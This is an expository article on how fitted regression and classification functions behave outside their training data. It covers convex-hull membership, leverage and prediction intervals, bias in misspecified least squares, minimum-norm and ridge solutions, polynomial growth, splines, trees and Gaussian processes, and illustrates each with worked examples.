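# How fitted regression and classification functions behave outside their training data, and what the margin of a support vector machine does there

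## Fitted functions, decision boundaries and the edge of the data

In statistics and machine learning, a fitted function is a rule for predicting one quantity from others, with parameters that an algorithm has adjusted to match a set of known examples. These examples, called the training data, each pair an input, such as the floor area and age of a house, with an output, such as its sale price. The fitted function returns a value for any input of the right format, including inputs beyond all the examples, where using it is called extrapolation. The value it returns there depends on the form of the function and the method used to fit it, and two functions that agree on the training data can differ elsewhere by any amount. This is true of the straight lines of elementary statistics, neural networks, and support vector machines, which are classifiers that place the border between two classes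 as far as possible from the nearest examples.

### Fitting by minimising a loss

Fitting requires a family of candidate functions and a way to compare them. The family might be all straight lines f(x) = a + bx, with a and b as the parameters. The comparison uses a loss function, which takes a prediction and the true output and returns a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The average loss over the n training examples is the training error, or empirical risk:

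R(f) = (1/n) · [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The fitting algorithm searches the family for the function with the lowest training error, often with an added penalty on complicated functions. The analyst wants to minimise the expected loss on new examples, but calculating it would require knowing the probability distribution that generates them. As Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities*, the analyst therefore uses the training error instead. With enough data and a suitably restricted family, minimising the training error works well for new examples from the same distribution.

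In regression the output is a number, and the usual loss is the squared error (y − f(x))². In classification the output is one of finitely many classes. The obvious loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, but it gives a search algorithm little guidance, because a small change in the parameters usually changes no predictions. Most classifiers therefore first compute a real number, the score f(x), and are trained with a smoother loss on that score. With two classes coded as +1 and −1, a common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). For an example of class +1, a score of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05 and a score of −3 gives a loss of about 3.05.

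The sign of the score then gives the class. *Predictor zoo*, a set of university lecture notes (Meila, 2023), defines one decision region as all inputs with f(x) > 0, the other as all inputs with f(x) < 0, and the decision boundary as the inputs where f(x) = 0. Together these sets cover the entire input space. If the score is x₁ − x₂, the boundary is a diagonal line that splits the plane into two infinite half-planes. Even if all the training points sit in one small patch near the origin, the rest of the plane is still divided between the two classes.

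Many different score functions produce the same partition. Doubling every score, for instance, moves no input across the boundary, but it changes the confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it predicts. Under the usual conversion, 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))), a score of 2 becomes a probability of 0.88 and a score of 4 becomes 0.98.

These calculations do not mark where the data run out. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) gives the example of a linear model in which one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income. The same model implies that fifty more years add $50,000. Its confidence intervals do widen with leverage, a measure of how far an input lies from the training inputs, but the usual formula for them is valid only if the model is still correct at that distance. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a neural network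 also performs the same operation on an input far from its training data as on one close to it, and so produces its output just as fluently.

### The convex hull

The edge of the data is easy to locate when there is only one input variable. King (2009) uses an example with observations at 0, 1 and 3. A prediction at one of those values is based directly on data, one elsewhere between 0 and 3 is an interpolation, and one below 0 or above 3 is an extrapolation.

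For several variables the usual generalisation is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the training points. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. In the plane the hull is a polygon, the shape that a rubber band takes when stretched around pins at the data points. An equivalent description is more useful for computing: the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. A point p belongs to it exactly when there are weights w₁, …, wₙ such that

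w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = p,  w₁ + … + wₙ = 1,  and every wᵢ ≥ 0.

Filippozzi, Gonçalves and Santos (2021), in *First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem*, note that this is a feasibility problem in linear programming, the standard technique for deciding whether a system of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. If no such weights exist, some hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) has p strictly on one side and all the training points on the other. The weights or the hyperplane therefore provide a proof of the answer that anyone can check.

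Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the new point is (3, 3). Each of its coordinates lies between 0 and 4, so checking one variable at a time reveals nothing unusual. For a weighted average of the training points to equal (3, 3), (4, 0) and (0, 4) must each have weight 3/4. The weights must sum to one, which leaves −1/2 for (0, 0). Negative weights are not allowed, so the new point is outside the convex hull. The line x₁ + x₂ = 5 also separates it from the training points, since its coordinates sum to 6 and theirs sum to at most 4. The point (1, 2) is inside the hull, with weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 on the training points in the order listed.

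The same thing happens in real records. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, imagine a medical training set in which patients are between 25 and 60 years old, but the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A Hispanic patient aged 50 is then outside the hull, although neither the age nor the ethnicity is new. If ethnicity is coded as 1 for Hispanic and 0 otherwise, a weighted average of the patients' codes can equal 1 only if all the weight falls on Hispanic patients, and no average of their ages exceeds 40. Yousefzadeh and Cao also compute the point of the hull nearest to an input, which shows how far outside the input lies and in which direction. For (3, 3) above, that point is (2, 2), at a distance of about 1.41.

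The weights test is practical because it avoids constructing the hull. According to King and Zeng, the number of faces of a hull can grow roughly as n to the power k/2 for n points and k variables, and few people had attempted the construction with more than eight or nine variables. Their linear program does not list the faces and finishes in seconds even with very many variables.

### Two confusions of terms

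"Interpolation" has a second meaning, unrelated to where the new input lies. In approximation theory, interpolating a data set means finding a function that passes exactly through every point, and machine learning researchers use the word this way for models with zero training error. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) uses both senses within a few paragraphs. The second sense is the main one in the literature on models that fit their training data perfectly and still predict new examples well, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls benign interpolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, warn against mixing the two.

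Neither sense of interpolation implies the other. A straight line fitted to noisy points misses most of them, so it does not interpolate the data, but a prediction in the middle of those points is still an interpolation in the geometric sense. A polynomial that passes through every training point interpolates the data, but evaluating it beyond the last point is extrapolation.

The other confusion is between "outside the hull" and "out-of-distribution", which describes inputs that come from a different distribution than the training inputs. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) presents the hull as one way to identify such inputs, counting samples inside it as in-distribution and samples outside it as out-of-distribution. Simple cases show that this test can misclassify samples both inside and outside the hull.

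A point can lie outside the hull of the training data and still be in-distribution. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from the same bell curve. Each has a 1/100 chance of being the largest and the same chance of being the smallest, so the last one falls outside the range of the other 99 with probability 2/100. Such cases become common with many variables, and Balestriero and colleagues argue that above about a hundred dimensions almost all new points are like this. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) reviews methods designed for such inputs, which matter in risk analysis because an event larger than any on record will eventually occur even if the underlying distribution never changes.

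Suppose that all training inputs lie either between 0 and 1 or between 9 and 10, and that new inputs later cluster around 5. The new inputs are out-of-distribution, but they are inside the convex hull of the training data because 5 lies between the two groups.

Some statisticians define extrapolation to include this second case. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define it as inference outside the support of the inputs, roughly the region where the training distribution can produce them. An input of 5 then counts as extrapolation, and the hundredth draw from the bell curve does not. This definition is arguably closer to what one wants to know. King and Zeng chose the hull anyway because, they argued, estimating the support from a sample is difficult or infeasible with more than a few variables, whereas anyone can check whether a point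 is in the hull. They concede that a point in an empty part of the hull may be farther from the data than a point just outside it.

### Why the data do not settle the continuation

Let f be any fitted function with training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and let h(x) be the product of the squared distances from x to each training input. This product is zero at every training input, because one of its factors is zero there, and positive everywhere else. So for any number c, the function f + c·h makes the same predictions as f on the training data and has the same training error under any loss. At any other input z, setting c = (t − f(z))/h(z) makes the new prediction equal to any chosen number t. In classification, adding the same term to the score can reverse the class at z without changing the class of any training point.

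If the outputs at King's three inputs, 0, 1 and 3, are also 0, 1 and 3, then f(x) = x fits perfectly. In one variable, adding the simpler term c·x(x − 1)(x − 3) does not change the fit, because the term is zero at all three inputs. But at x = 4 the prediction becomes 4 + 12c, which is 4 for c = 0, 16 for c = 1 and −8 for c = −1.

The argument applies inside the hull too. At x = 2 the same functions give 2, 0 and 4. Inside and outside differ only if we assume something about how fast the true function can change. Suppose its slope is always between 0 and 2. Then its value at x = 2 must be between 1 and 3, because there are data on both sides. At x = 4 it must be between 3 and 5, at x = 10 between 3 and 17, and the interval keeps widening as x increases. Pfister and Bühlmann turn this idea into a method. In its simplest version, they assume that the slope outside the support stays within the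 range it has inside, and they derive upper and lower limits on the function everywhere. King and Zeng prove a related result for pairs of models. If two functions agree near the centre of the data and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂ in size, then at distance d from that centre they differ by at most (L₁ + L₂)·d.

Nobody would propose f + c·h, with its artificial zeros, but the preference for x over x + x(x − 1)(x − 3) comes from an expectation about how the world behaves. The three data points are equally compatible with both. Collecting more data from the same range rules out particular rivals and leaves others, since the construction works for any finite n. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) notes that two models can agree on the whole training distribution and still differ outside its support, so even complete knowledge of that distribution would not be enough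 to choose between them. Testing on held-out examples from the same distribution therefore cannot show which continuation is right.

Something other than the data has to determine a fitted function's values outside the training data. Sometimes it is knowledge of a mechanism. In an example from Pfister and Bühlmann, physicists measure gravity in a laboratory and use the result to calculate the energy of a rocket launch. Aboutaleb and colleagues describe an economist who has observed demand only over a narrow range of prices. A curved function may fit those observations best, but the economist uses a falling straight line to predict demand at other prices because, in theory, demand falls as price rises. Often, though, nobody makes the choice explicitly, and it follows from the method. If the family contains only straight lines, f + c·h is not a candidate, and training data at two different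 inputs are enough for least squares to determine the whole line. A more flexible family may contain many functions that fit the training data equally well, and the predictions beyond the data then depend on which one the fitting algorithm returns.

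## Linear least squares away from the data

### The solution and its variance

Linear regression restricts the family to functions of the form f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ and uses the squared error as the loss. For a compact notation, put a 1 in front of each training input, stack the results as the rows of a matrix X with n rows and p = k + 1 columns, and collect the outputs in a vector y. The predictions at the training inputs are then Xb, and the training error is proportional to ‖y − Xb‖², the squared length of the vector of errors. Setting its derivative with respect to b to zero gives

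Xᵀ(y − Xb) = 0,  and therefore  b̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The inverse exists if no column of X is a combination of the other columns, which requires at least as many examples as parameters.

The prediction at a new input x₀ (again with a leading 1) is x₀ᵀb̂. This is a weighted sum of the training outputs, w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, with weights w = X(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀ that depend only on the inputs. The weights add up to one, and averaging the training inputs with them gives x₀. The weights can be negative, and at least one must be when x₀ lies outside the convex hull of the training inputs, because the hull contains every point that is an average of those inputs with nonnegative weights.

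Now suppose that the true relation really is linear, and that each output also contains independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The variance of a weighted sum of independent terms is σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²), and substituting the formula for w gives

Var(x₀ᵀb̂) = σ² · x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀.

The factor after σ² is the leverage of x₀, written h(x₀) below. It equals the sum of the squared weights, so it is large when the prediction depends heavily on a few training outputs. Rohlfs (2022) points out in *Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training* that no weight can exceed one in size when x₀ is a training input, but weights can exceed one in size when x₀ is a new input.

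With one input variable the formula becomes simple. Subtracting the mean x̄ from every input leaves the predictions unchanged and makes XᵀX diagonal, with entries n and Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared deviations (xᵢ − x̄)². The new input becomes (1, x₀ − x̄), and so

h(x₀) = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx.

The 1/n comes from uncertainty about the height of the line at the mean, and the other term from uncertainty about its slope.

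Take the eleven inputs 0, 1, …, 10. Their mean is 5 and Sxx is 110. The standard error of the fitted line is σ√h. A new observation also has noise of its own, so the standard error for predicting one is σ√(1 + h), as Carnegie Mellon University's *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015) derives. In units of σ, the results are:

| x₀ | Leverage | Standard error of the line | Standard error for a new observation |
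|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 2.14 | 1.46 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 4.30 | 4.42 |

At x₀ = 50, which is beyond the last point by four times the width of the data, the standard error for a new observation is only about four times as large as in the middle of the data. At x₀ = 20, the fitted value gives the output at x = 10 a weight of 0.77 and the output at x = 0 a weight of −0.59, so it extends the difference between the two ends of the data.

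### The error that the variance leaves out

Suppose the true relation on the same grid is y = x², without noise. The least-squares line is y = 10x − 15, which accounts for 93% of the variance of the outputs. Its error is 100 − 85 = 15 at x = 10, 400 − 185 = 215 at x = 20, and 2,015 at x = 50.

An analyst who did not know the true relation would estimate σ from the residuals, the differences between the outputs and the line, and get 9.8. The resulting 95% prediction intervals cover all eleven training points, but at x = 20 the interval runs from about 146 to 224.

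The interval fails because its derivation assumes that the line is right on average. If m(x) is the true mean output at x, the expected squared error of the fitted line at x₀ is

(w₁m(x₁) + … + wₙm(xₙ) − m(x₀))² + σ²h(x₀).

The squared bracket is the squared bias, which is zero everywhere if m is linear. Otherwise it depends on the unknown true value at x₀. In the example the error is (x₀ − 5)² − 10, which grows with the square of the distance, while the standard error grows only in proportion to the distance. The estimate of σ includes the misfit within the data, but only as noise of constant size.

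If we repeated each of the eleven inputs a hundred times, the leverage at x = 20 would fall from 2.14 to 0.02 and the interval around the prediction would narrow, but the error would still be 215.

A plot of the residuals would show the problem here, because they are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. But with noise of standard deviation 30, a misfit of at most 15 would be hard to see in eleven observations. The error at x = 20 would still be about five times the standard error of the line.

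Such errors occur in practice. An example from Carnegie Mellon University fits a line to thousands of records of deaths and temperature in Chicago. The line's confidence limits are narrow. They widen away from the mean temperature, but not enough to include a flexible curve fitted to the same data, which suggests that the line is systematically wrong at high temperatures. *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (Bartley, Hanks and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from American lakes, where a line describes the relation between log phosphorus and log chlorophyll well over a moderate range but not in very nutrient-poor or nutrient-rich lakes.

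A wrong model matters much less if the new cases come from the same population as the training cases. Rohlfs notes that the bias in a coefficient is then the same in both groups, so it distorts the coefficient's interpretation without making the forecasts generalise worse. He leaves open the problem of new cases from a different population.

### Using leverage to flag extrapolation

Leverage can still serve as a warning, because calculating it does not require the output at x₀. The usual rule, which goes back to R. Dennis Cook, treats a prediction as extrapolation if h(x₀) exceeds the largest leverage of any training input. On the grid above, the limit is 0.32, and exactly the inputs from 0 to 10 pass.

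With many variables, the rule detects combinations that are hard to notice by eye. In *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022) fitted a linear model of disease progression to ten measurements on diabetes patients, then searched for the settings with the highest predicted progression, keeping each measurement within its observed range. The resulting settings combine high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is physically impossible because the total includes LDL. Their leverage is 8.62, against a maximum of 0.18 in the training data, so even if the model were correct, the standard error would be about seven times that of the most extreme patient.

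Another common limit is two or three times the average training leverage. The training leverages add up to p, so their average is p/n. On the grid p/n is 0.18, and a limit of three times this value accepts inputs from about −2.1 to 12.1. A single outlier in the training data could raise the maximum leverage so much that a limit based on it would accept almost any input, and a limit based on the average is less sensitive to this. The statistical program JMP offers both limits, with default multipliers of 1 for the maximum and 3 for the average (*Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics*, 2025).

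For models other than least squares, Ash and colleagues use Hotelling's T², a squared distance from the mean of the training inputs that allows for their spread and correlation:

T² = (x₀ − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x₀ − x̄),

where S is the sample covariance matrix. For a linear model with an intercept, T² equals (n − 1)(h(x₀) − 1/n), so both measures rank inputs identically. In other models T² has no such link to the prediction variance. Ash and colleagues therefore set the threshold from the training data, at the mean of the training T² values plus three standard deviations. With more variables than observations S has no inverse, and they mix it with a diagonal matrix to obtain one. In their simulations this kept false alarms below 5%, but with 100 variables and far fewer observations it also missed many of the extrapolated points.

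Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015), in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*, instead use the variance of the predicted mean to define a generalised independent variable hull. The hull contains every input at which this variance is no larger than its maximum over the training inputs. For linear regression this is Cook's rule, but it also works for models of counts or models with spatial effects. They tested it on simulated animal surveys that covered 45 cells of a 30 × 30 grid. In one survey concentrated around a central base, the model overestimated the total population by 57%, and by 16% when they restricted the estimate to cells inside the hull. When they modelled real counts of ribbon seals in the Bering Sea, two of their three models predicted implausibly high numbers along the southern edge of the study area, mostly outside the hull.

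This method has a weakness when a model predicts the logarithm of a count, because the variance of the predicted count is then roughly the squared prediction times the variance of its logarithm. If the model wrongly predicts almost no animals in a distant region, the variance there is also close to zero, and the region can be classified as inside the hull. High predictions are much more likely to be flagged as outside it.

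### Leverage regions and the convex hull

The inputs with leverage up to a fixed limit form an ellipsoid centred on the mean of the training inputs. If the limit is the largest training leverage, the ellipsoid contains the convex hull of the training inputs. This is because leverage is a convex function, so its value at a weighted average of points is at most the largest of its values at those points. An input whose leverage exceeds the limit is therefore outside the hull. KTH's *Prediction accuracy and model assessment* (2022) recommends checking the ellipsoid because it is much easier than checking the hull.

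A point outside the hull can also have a leverage below the limit, although Conn and colleagues and Bartley and colleagues both state the rule as if a leverage below the limit placed a point inside the hull. Take the three training points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) from the previous section. A linear model with an intercept fits any three outputs at these points exactly, so each point has leverage 1 and the limit is 1. At (2.5, 2.5) the weights are −1/4, 5/8 and 5/8. The negative weight means that the point is outside the hull, but its leverage is only 0.84. At (3, 3), which is farther out, the leverage is 1.38 and exceeds the limit.

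Leverage also depends on the model, unlike the hull of the inputs. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 9 and 10. For a straight line, leverage is lowest in the middle of the gap, at 5, where it is 0.25. This is correct if the relation is a line, since a line cannot bend between the two groups. If we add a squared term, the leverage at 5 rises to 5.4, while the largest training leverage is 0.80. The quadratic model treats x and x² as two variables, and the point (5, 25) is outside the convex hull of (0, 0), (1, 1), (9, 81) and (10, 100). Conn and colleagues show similar holes in the middle of the data for models with two variables. So leverage can reveal a gap inside the hull of the inputs, but only if the analyst has already chosen a model that allows for curvature there.

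### More parameters than data

If the model has more parameters than training examples, XᵀX has no inverse and infinitely many coefficient vectors may fit the data exactly. A common choice among them is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest Euclidean length ‖b‖. The models below have no intercept, so p is the number of input variables.

Any coefficient vector can be written as b = u + v, where u is a linear combination of the training inputs and v is perpendicular to all of them. Since Xv = 0, v has no effect on the training predictions, but it adds to the length of b because ‖b‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖². The minimum-norm solution therefore has v = 0. If the training inputs are linearly independent, this solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

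If a new input x₀ moves a distance t in a direction d perpendicular to all the training inputs, the prediction changes by t·dᵀb, which is zero because b is a linear combination of those inputs. The fitted function is therefore constant along every such direction, however far the input moves.

For example, if the only training input is (1, 2) and its output is 5, an exact fit requires b₁ + 2b₂ = 5. The shortest solution is (1, 2), which predicts 5 at every point (1, 2) + t(2, −1) because the direction (2, −1) is perpendicular to the training input. The coefficients (5, 0) also fit exactly, but they predict 5 + 10t at those points.

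Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the coefficients a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest, finds the same solution if it starts at zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the short proof. Each step adds a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xb), a combination of training inputs, so coefficients that start at zero never gain a part perpendicular to those inputs. Any perpendicular part they start with stays unchanged, and the function keeps that slope in the unseen directions.

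The flatness also depends on the norm we use to measure the length of the coefficient vector. Among the coefficients that fit the single example above, the pair with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 2.5), and its prediction changes by −2.5t along the direction (2, −1). *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies other such norms and finds that both the norm and the distribution of the data can affect whether an exact fit to noisy data still predicts well.

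The flat fit is correct only if the true function is also flat in these directions. If the true function is linear with coefficients β, the minimum-norm solution replaces the part of β perpendicular to the training inputs with zero. Hastie and colleagues calculate that with n examples, p parameters and inputs that vary equally in all directions, this loses on average a fraction 1 − n/p of the squared length of β, or half when p = 2n.

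The variance formula does not show this. When XᵀX has no inverse, the natural way to extend the formula is to use the pseudoinverse, which inverts XᵀX in the directions the data span and is zero in the others. Those other directions then add nothing to the variance. In the example with one training point, the extended leverage is 1 at (1, 2) + t(2, −1) for every t.

A more informative measure is the distance from the new input to the span of the training inputs, the set of all their linear combinations. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (Raginsky and Recht, 2026) bounds the error of a minimum-norm fit without probabilistic assumptions. For a single new example, the squared error equals the squared distance to the span times the increase in ‖b‖² needed to fit that example as well. Suppose the true output at (3, 1) is 10. The old fit predicts 5, so the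 squared error is 25. The squared distance to the span is 5, and the shortest coefficient vector that fits both examples is (3, 1), which raises ‖b‖² from 5 to 10, so the product is also 25. The distance can be computed from the inputs alone, but the increase in ‖b‖² depends on the unknown output, so a usable error bound requires an assumption about the length of the true coefficient vector.

Real data often vary a great deal in some directions and only slightly in others. Ridge regression deals with this by minimising (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖², where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The solution satisfies (XᵀX + nλI)b = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Let v now be an eigenvector of XᵀX, a direction along which the training inputs have sum of squares s. Multiplying the equation by vᵀ shows that ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient along v by

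s/(s + nλ).

If nλ = 1, ridge keeps 99% of the coefficient in a direction with s = 100 and about 1% in a direction with s = 0.01. The ridge coefficient is exactly zero in any direction with s = 0, and the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ approaches zero.

In weakly spanned directions this shrinkage greatly reduces the variance. The least-squares coefficient along v has variance σ²/s, which is 100σ² for s = 0.01, and ridge regression reduces it to about 0.01σ². Whether that improves predictions depends on the true coefficients. For new inputs from the training distribution, Hastie and colleagues find that a well-chosen λ always beats the minimum-norm solution if the inputs vary equally in all directions. But *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) shows that when the data vary very unequally, the minimum-norm solution can already shrink the coefficients too much, so that scaling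 it up reduces the test error. For an input far out along a weakly spanned direction, the bias can be large. If the true slope there is 2, the ridge slope in the example averages about 0.02, so at a distance of 10 the prediction is on average almost 20 too low.

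## How polynomials, splines, trees and kernel methods continue past the data

### Polynomials

Least squares fits a polynomial b₀ + b₁x + … + bₙxⁿ by treating the powers of x as separate input variables, so the leverage formula applies unchanged. With training points at x = 0, 1, …, 10, the standard error of the fitted value at x = 12.5 is 0.78σ for a straight line, 26σ for a polynomial of degree 5 and about 21,000σ for one of degree 10.

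A classical inequality due to Chebyshev shows how fast polynomials can grow outside an interval. Rescale the inputs so that the data fill the interval from −1 to 1, which moves 12.5 to 1.5. If a polynomial p of degree n stays between −M and M on the whole interval, then at every x outside it

|p(x)| ≤ M · |Tₙ(x)|,  where Tₙ(x) = ½[(x + √(x² − 1))ⁿ + (x − √(x² − 1))ⁿ].

Tₙ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree n. *Convergence rate for weighted polynomial approximation on the real line* (2020) gives the inequality in this form. No smaller bound is possible, because Tₙ itself stays between −1 and 1 on the interval.

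At x = 1.5, x + √(x² − 1) is about 2.618, so each additional degree multiplies the bound by roughly 2.6. T₂ is 3.5 there, T₅ is 61.5 and T₁₀ is about 7,564. The growth is much slower closer to the data, and T₁₀ is only about 42 at x = 1.1.

The inequality also applies to the difference between two polynomials. Two fits of degree 10 that never differ by more than 0.01 on the interval would look like the same curve on a plot of the data, but at x = 1.5 they can differ by as much as 75.6.

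High-degree polynomials that interpolate equally spaced points can also oscillate widely inside the interval, near its ends, which is called Runge's phenomenon. For example, the polynomial of degree 10 that matches 1/(1 + 25x²) at eleven equally spaced points from −1 to 1 equals 1.92 at x = 0.95, where the function equals 0.04. The oscillations get worse as the degree rises, even though the data contain no noise. A least-squares fit of much lower degree prevents them. Placing the points more densely near the ends does too, but a polynomial of degree 10 can still grow rapidly outside the interval.

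### The best degree for extrapolating a smooth function

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, work out how accurately a polynomial can extrapolate a very smooth function. They assume N + 1 equally spaced samples on [−1, 1], each with an error of at most ε. They also assume that the function is analytic inside an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point there. Its absolute value must be at most Q inside the ellipse. The lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes add up to ρ, which is larger for smoother functions.

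Raising the degree M of a least-squares fit has two opposite effects on the error at a point x > 1. Let r = (x + √(x² − 1))/ρ. The part of the function that the polynomial cannot represent contributes an error of about Q·rᴹ, which shrinks with M if r < 1. The sampling errors contribute about ε·(ρr)ᴹ. Since ρr is x + √(x² − 1), this is the Chebyshev growth from above. The two contributions balance at

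M = log(Q/ε)/log ρ,

which does not depend on x. Demanet and Townsend also cap the degree at ½√N, because fits to equally spaced samples become unstable well above that.

With enough samples to reach the balancing degree, the error at x is about Q·(ε/Q)^α, where α = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1))/log ρ. α is 1 at the edge of the data and falls to 0 at x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2. Demanet and Townsend use the example 1/(1 + x²), for which ρ = 1 + √2. The table uses Q = 1 and omits a constant and the factor 1/(1 − r), which rises from about 3 at x = 1.1 to about 9 at x = 1.3.

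| x | α | Error if ε = 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Error if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.26 |
| 1.3 | 0.14 | 6 × 10⁻³ | 0.52 |

The first error level, the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, allows a degree of 40 and requires about 6,700 samples. With errors of 0.01, which would be good for a physical measurement, the best degree is 5, and at x = 1.3 the error is larger than the function's value of 0.37. Past x = 1.41 the theory gives no guarantee. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth there, but it is infinite at the imaginary numbers i and −i, which limit the size of the ellipse.

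Demanet and Townsend also prove that no other method can do substantially better. They construct a function that never exceeds ε on [−1, 1] but grows outside it at the rate in the table. No method can distinguish this function from zero using samples with errors of size ε, so any method must be wrong about one of the two. Once there are enough samples for the balancing degree, more of them do not help against such worst-case errors, but they do help if the errors are independent and random, because the fit averages them and the contribution of the noise falls in proportion to 1/√N.

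### Splines, trees and nearest neighbours

A cubic spline consists of cubic polynomials joined at points called knots, with matching values, slopes and second derivatives. *Hessian Based Smoothing Splines for Manifold Learning* (2023) counts 4(N − 1) coefficients in the N − 1 pieces of a spline through N points, but only 4N − 6 equations from the joins and the data. The natural cubic spline adds the two missing equations by setting the second derivative to zero at the first and last knots, and it continues beyond them as a straight line.

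According to *Estimating Associations Between Cumulative Exposure and Health* (2025), the natural spline is the only function that minimises the total squared second derivative, ∫g″(x)²dx, among all smooth functions through the data. A bend outside the data would add to this integral without improving the fit, so the spline continues as a straight line. The same reasoning covers smoothing splines, which trade some accuracy at the data points for a smaller integral.

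The direction of the line depends mostly on the last few points. For y = x² on the grid 0, 1, …, 10, the natural spline has a slope of 19.4 at x = 10, close to the true slope of 20. It predicts 294 at x = 20, where the true value is 400 and the least-squares line of the previous section predicted 185. But if the output at x = 10 is too high by 1, the spline's prediction at x = 20 rises by 13.7, and the least-squares prediction rises by 0.77.

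A regression tree splits the inputs repeatedly by comparing one variable with a threshold, and predicts the average training output in each of the resulting cells, or leaves. The outermost cells have no outer edge, so the prediction stays constant as a variable moves outward past its last threshold, although it can still change with the other variables. Random forests average many trees and boosted trees add them up, so both also become constant. A k-nearest-neighbours prediction, which averages the outputs of the k closest training points, becomes constant too. In one dimension, all inputs past the same end of the data have the same k closest points.

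Shen and Meinshausen (2023) note in *Engression* that a constant continuation can be an advantage, because a tree ensemble's predictions never leave the range of observed outputs. For y = x², no prediction can exceed 100.

### Gaussian kernels and the prior mean

The Gaussian kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A Gaussian process uses it to describe an unknown function as random. Before any data, the function's value at each input has mean μ and variance s², and k gives the correlation between the values at two inputs. Let K be the matrix of similarities between training inputs, k(x) the vector of similarities between x and the training inputs, and τ the noise variance divided by s². Given the data, the mean and variance of the function at x become

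m(x) = μ + k(x)ᵀ(K + τI)⁻¹(y − μ),  v(x) = s²[1 − k(x)ᵀ(K + τI)⁻¹k(x)].

Far from all the training inputs, every entry of k(x) approaches zero, so the prediction approaches the prior mean μ and the variance rises toward the prior variance s². Kernel ridge regression uses the same prediction formula with μ = 0, so its predictions approach zero. The score of a Gaussian-kernel classifier also approaches a constant.

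Suppose there is one noiseless observation, y = 2 at x = 0, with μ = 0 and s = ℓ = 1. The prediction is 1.21 with a standard deviation of 0.80 at x = 1, 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.99 at x = 2, and 0.02 with a standard deviation of almost 1 at x = 3. Unlike the standard error of a least-squares line, this standard deviation levels off, at the prior standard deviation s. With a fixed kernel, the observed outputs do not affect it. If we set μ and s to the mean and standard deviation of the outputs in the x² example, 35 and 33, the 95% interval at x = 20 runs from about −29 to 99, which misses the true value of 400.

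The table compares the methods on these eleven points. The last column shows how much the prediction at x = 20 changes if the output at x = 10 is too high by 1.

| Method | Prediction at x = 20 | Prediction at x = 50 | Change at x = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | 185 | 485 | 0.77 |
| Least-squares parabola | 400 | 2,500 | 4.5 |
| Polynomial of degree 10 | 400 | 2,500 | 184,756 |
| Natural cubic spline | 294 | 877 | 13.7 |
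| Tree with one example per leaf | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Gaussian process, ℓ = 1 | 35 | 35 | 0 |

The parabola does best because its family contains the true function and little else. The degree-10 polynomial also reproduces x² exactly, but only if the data are noise-free. The Gaussian process would continue differently with another kernel. The linear kernel x·x′, for example, produces straight lines and a variance that grows with the square of the distance from zero.

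### What restrictions on the function can achieve

Shen and Meinshausen define extrapolation uncertainty to measure how much a restriction on the family of functions helps. The uncertainty at distance δ is the largest possible difference, at any input within δ of the training support, between two functions in the family that agree everywhere on that support. It is zero for linear functions and 2Lδ for functions whose slope never exceeds L in absolute value. For increasing functions it is infinite, because an increasing function can rise arbitrarily steeply just after the last training input.

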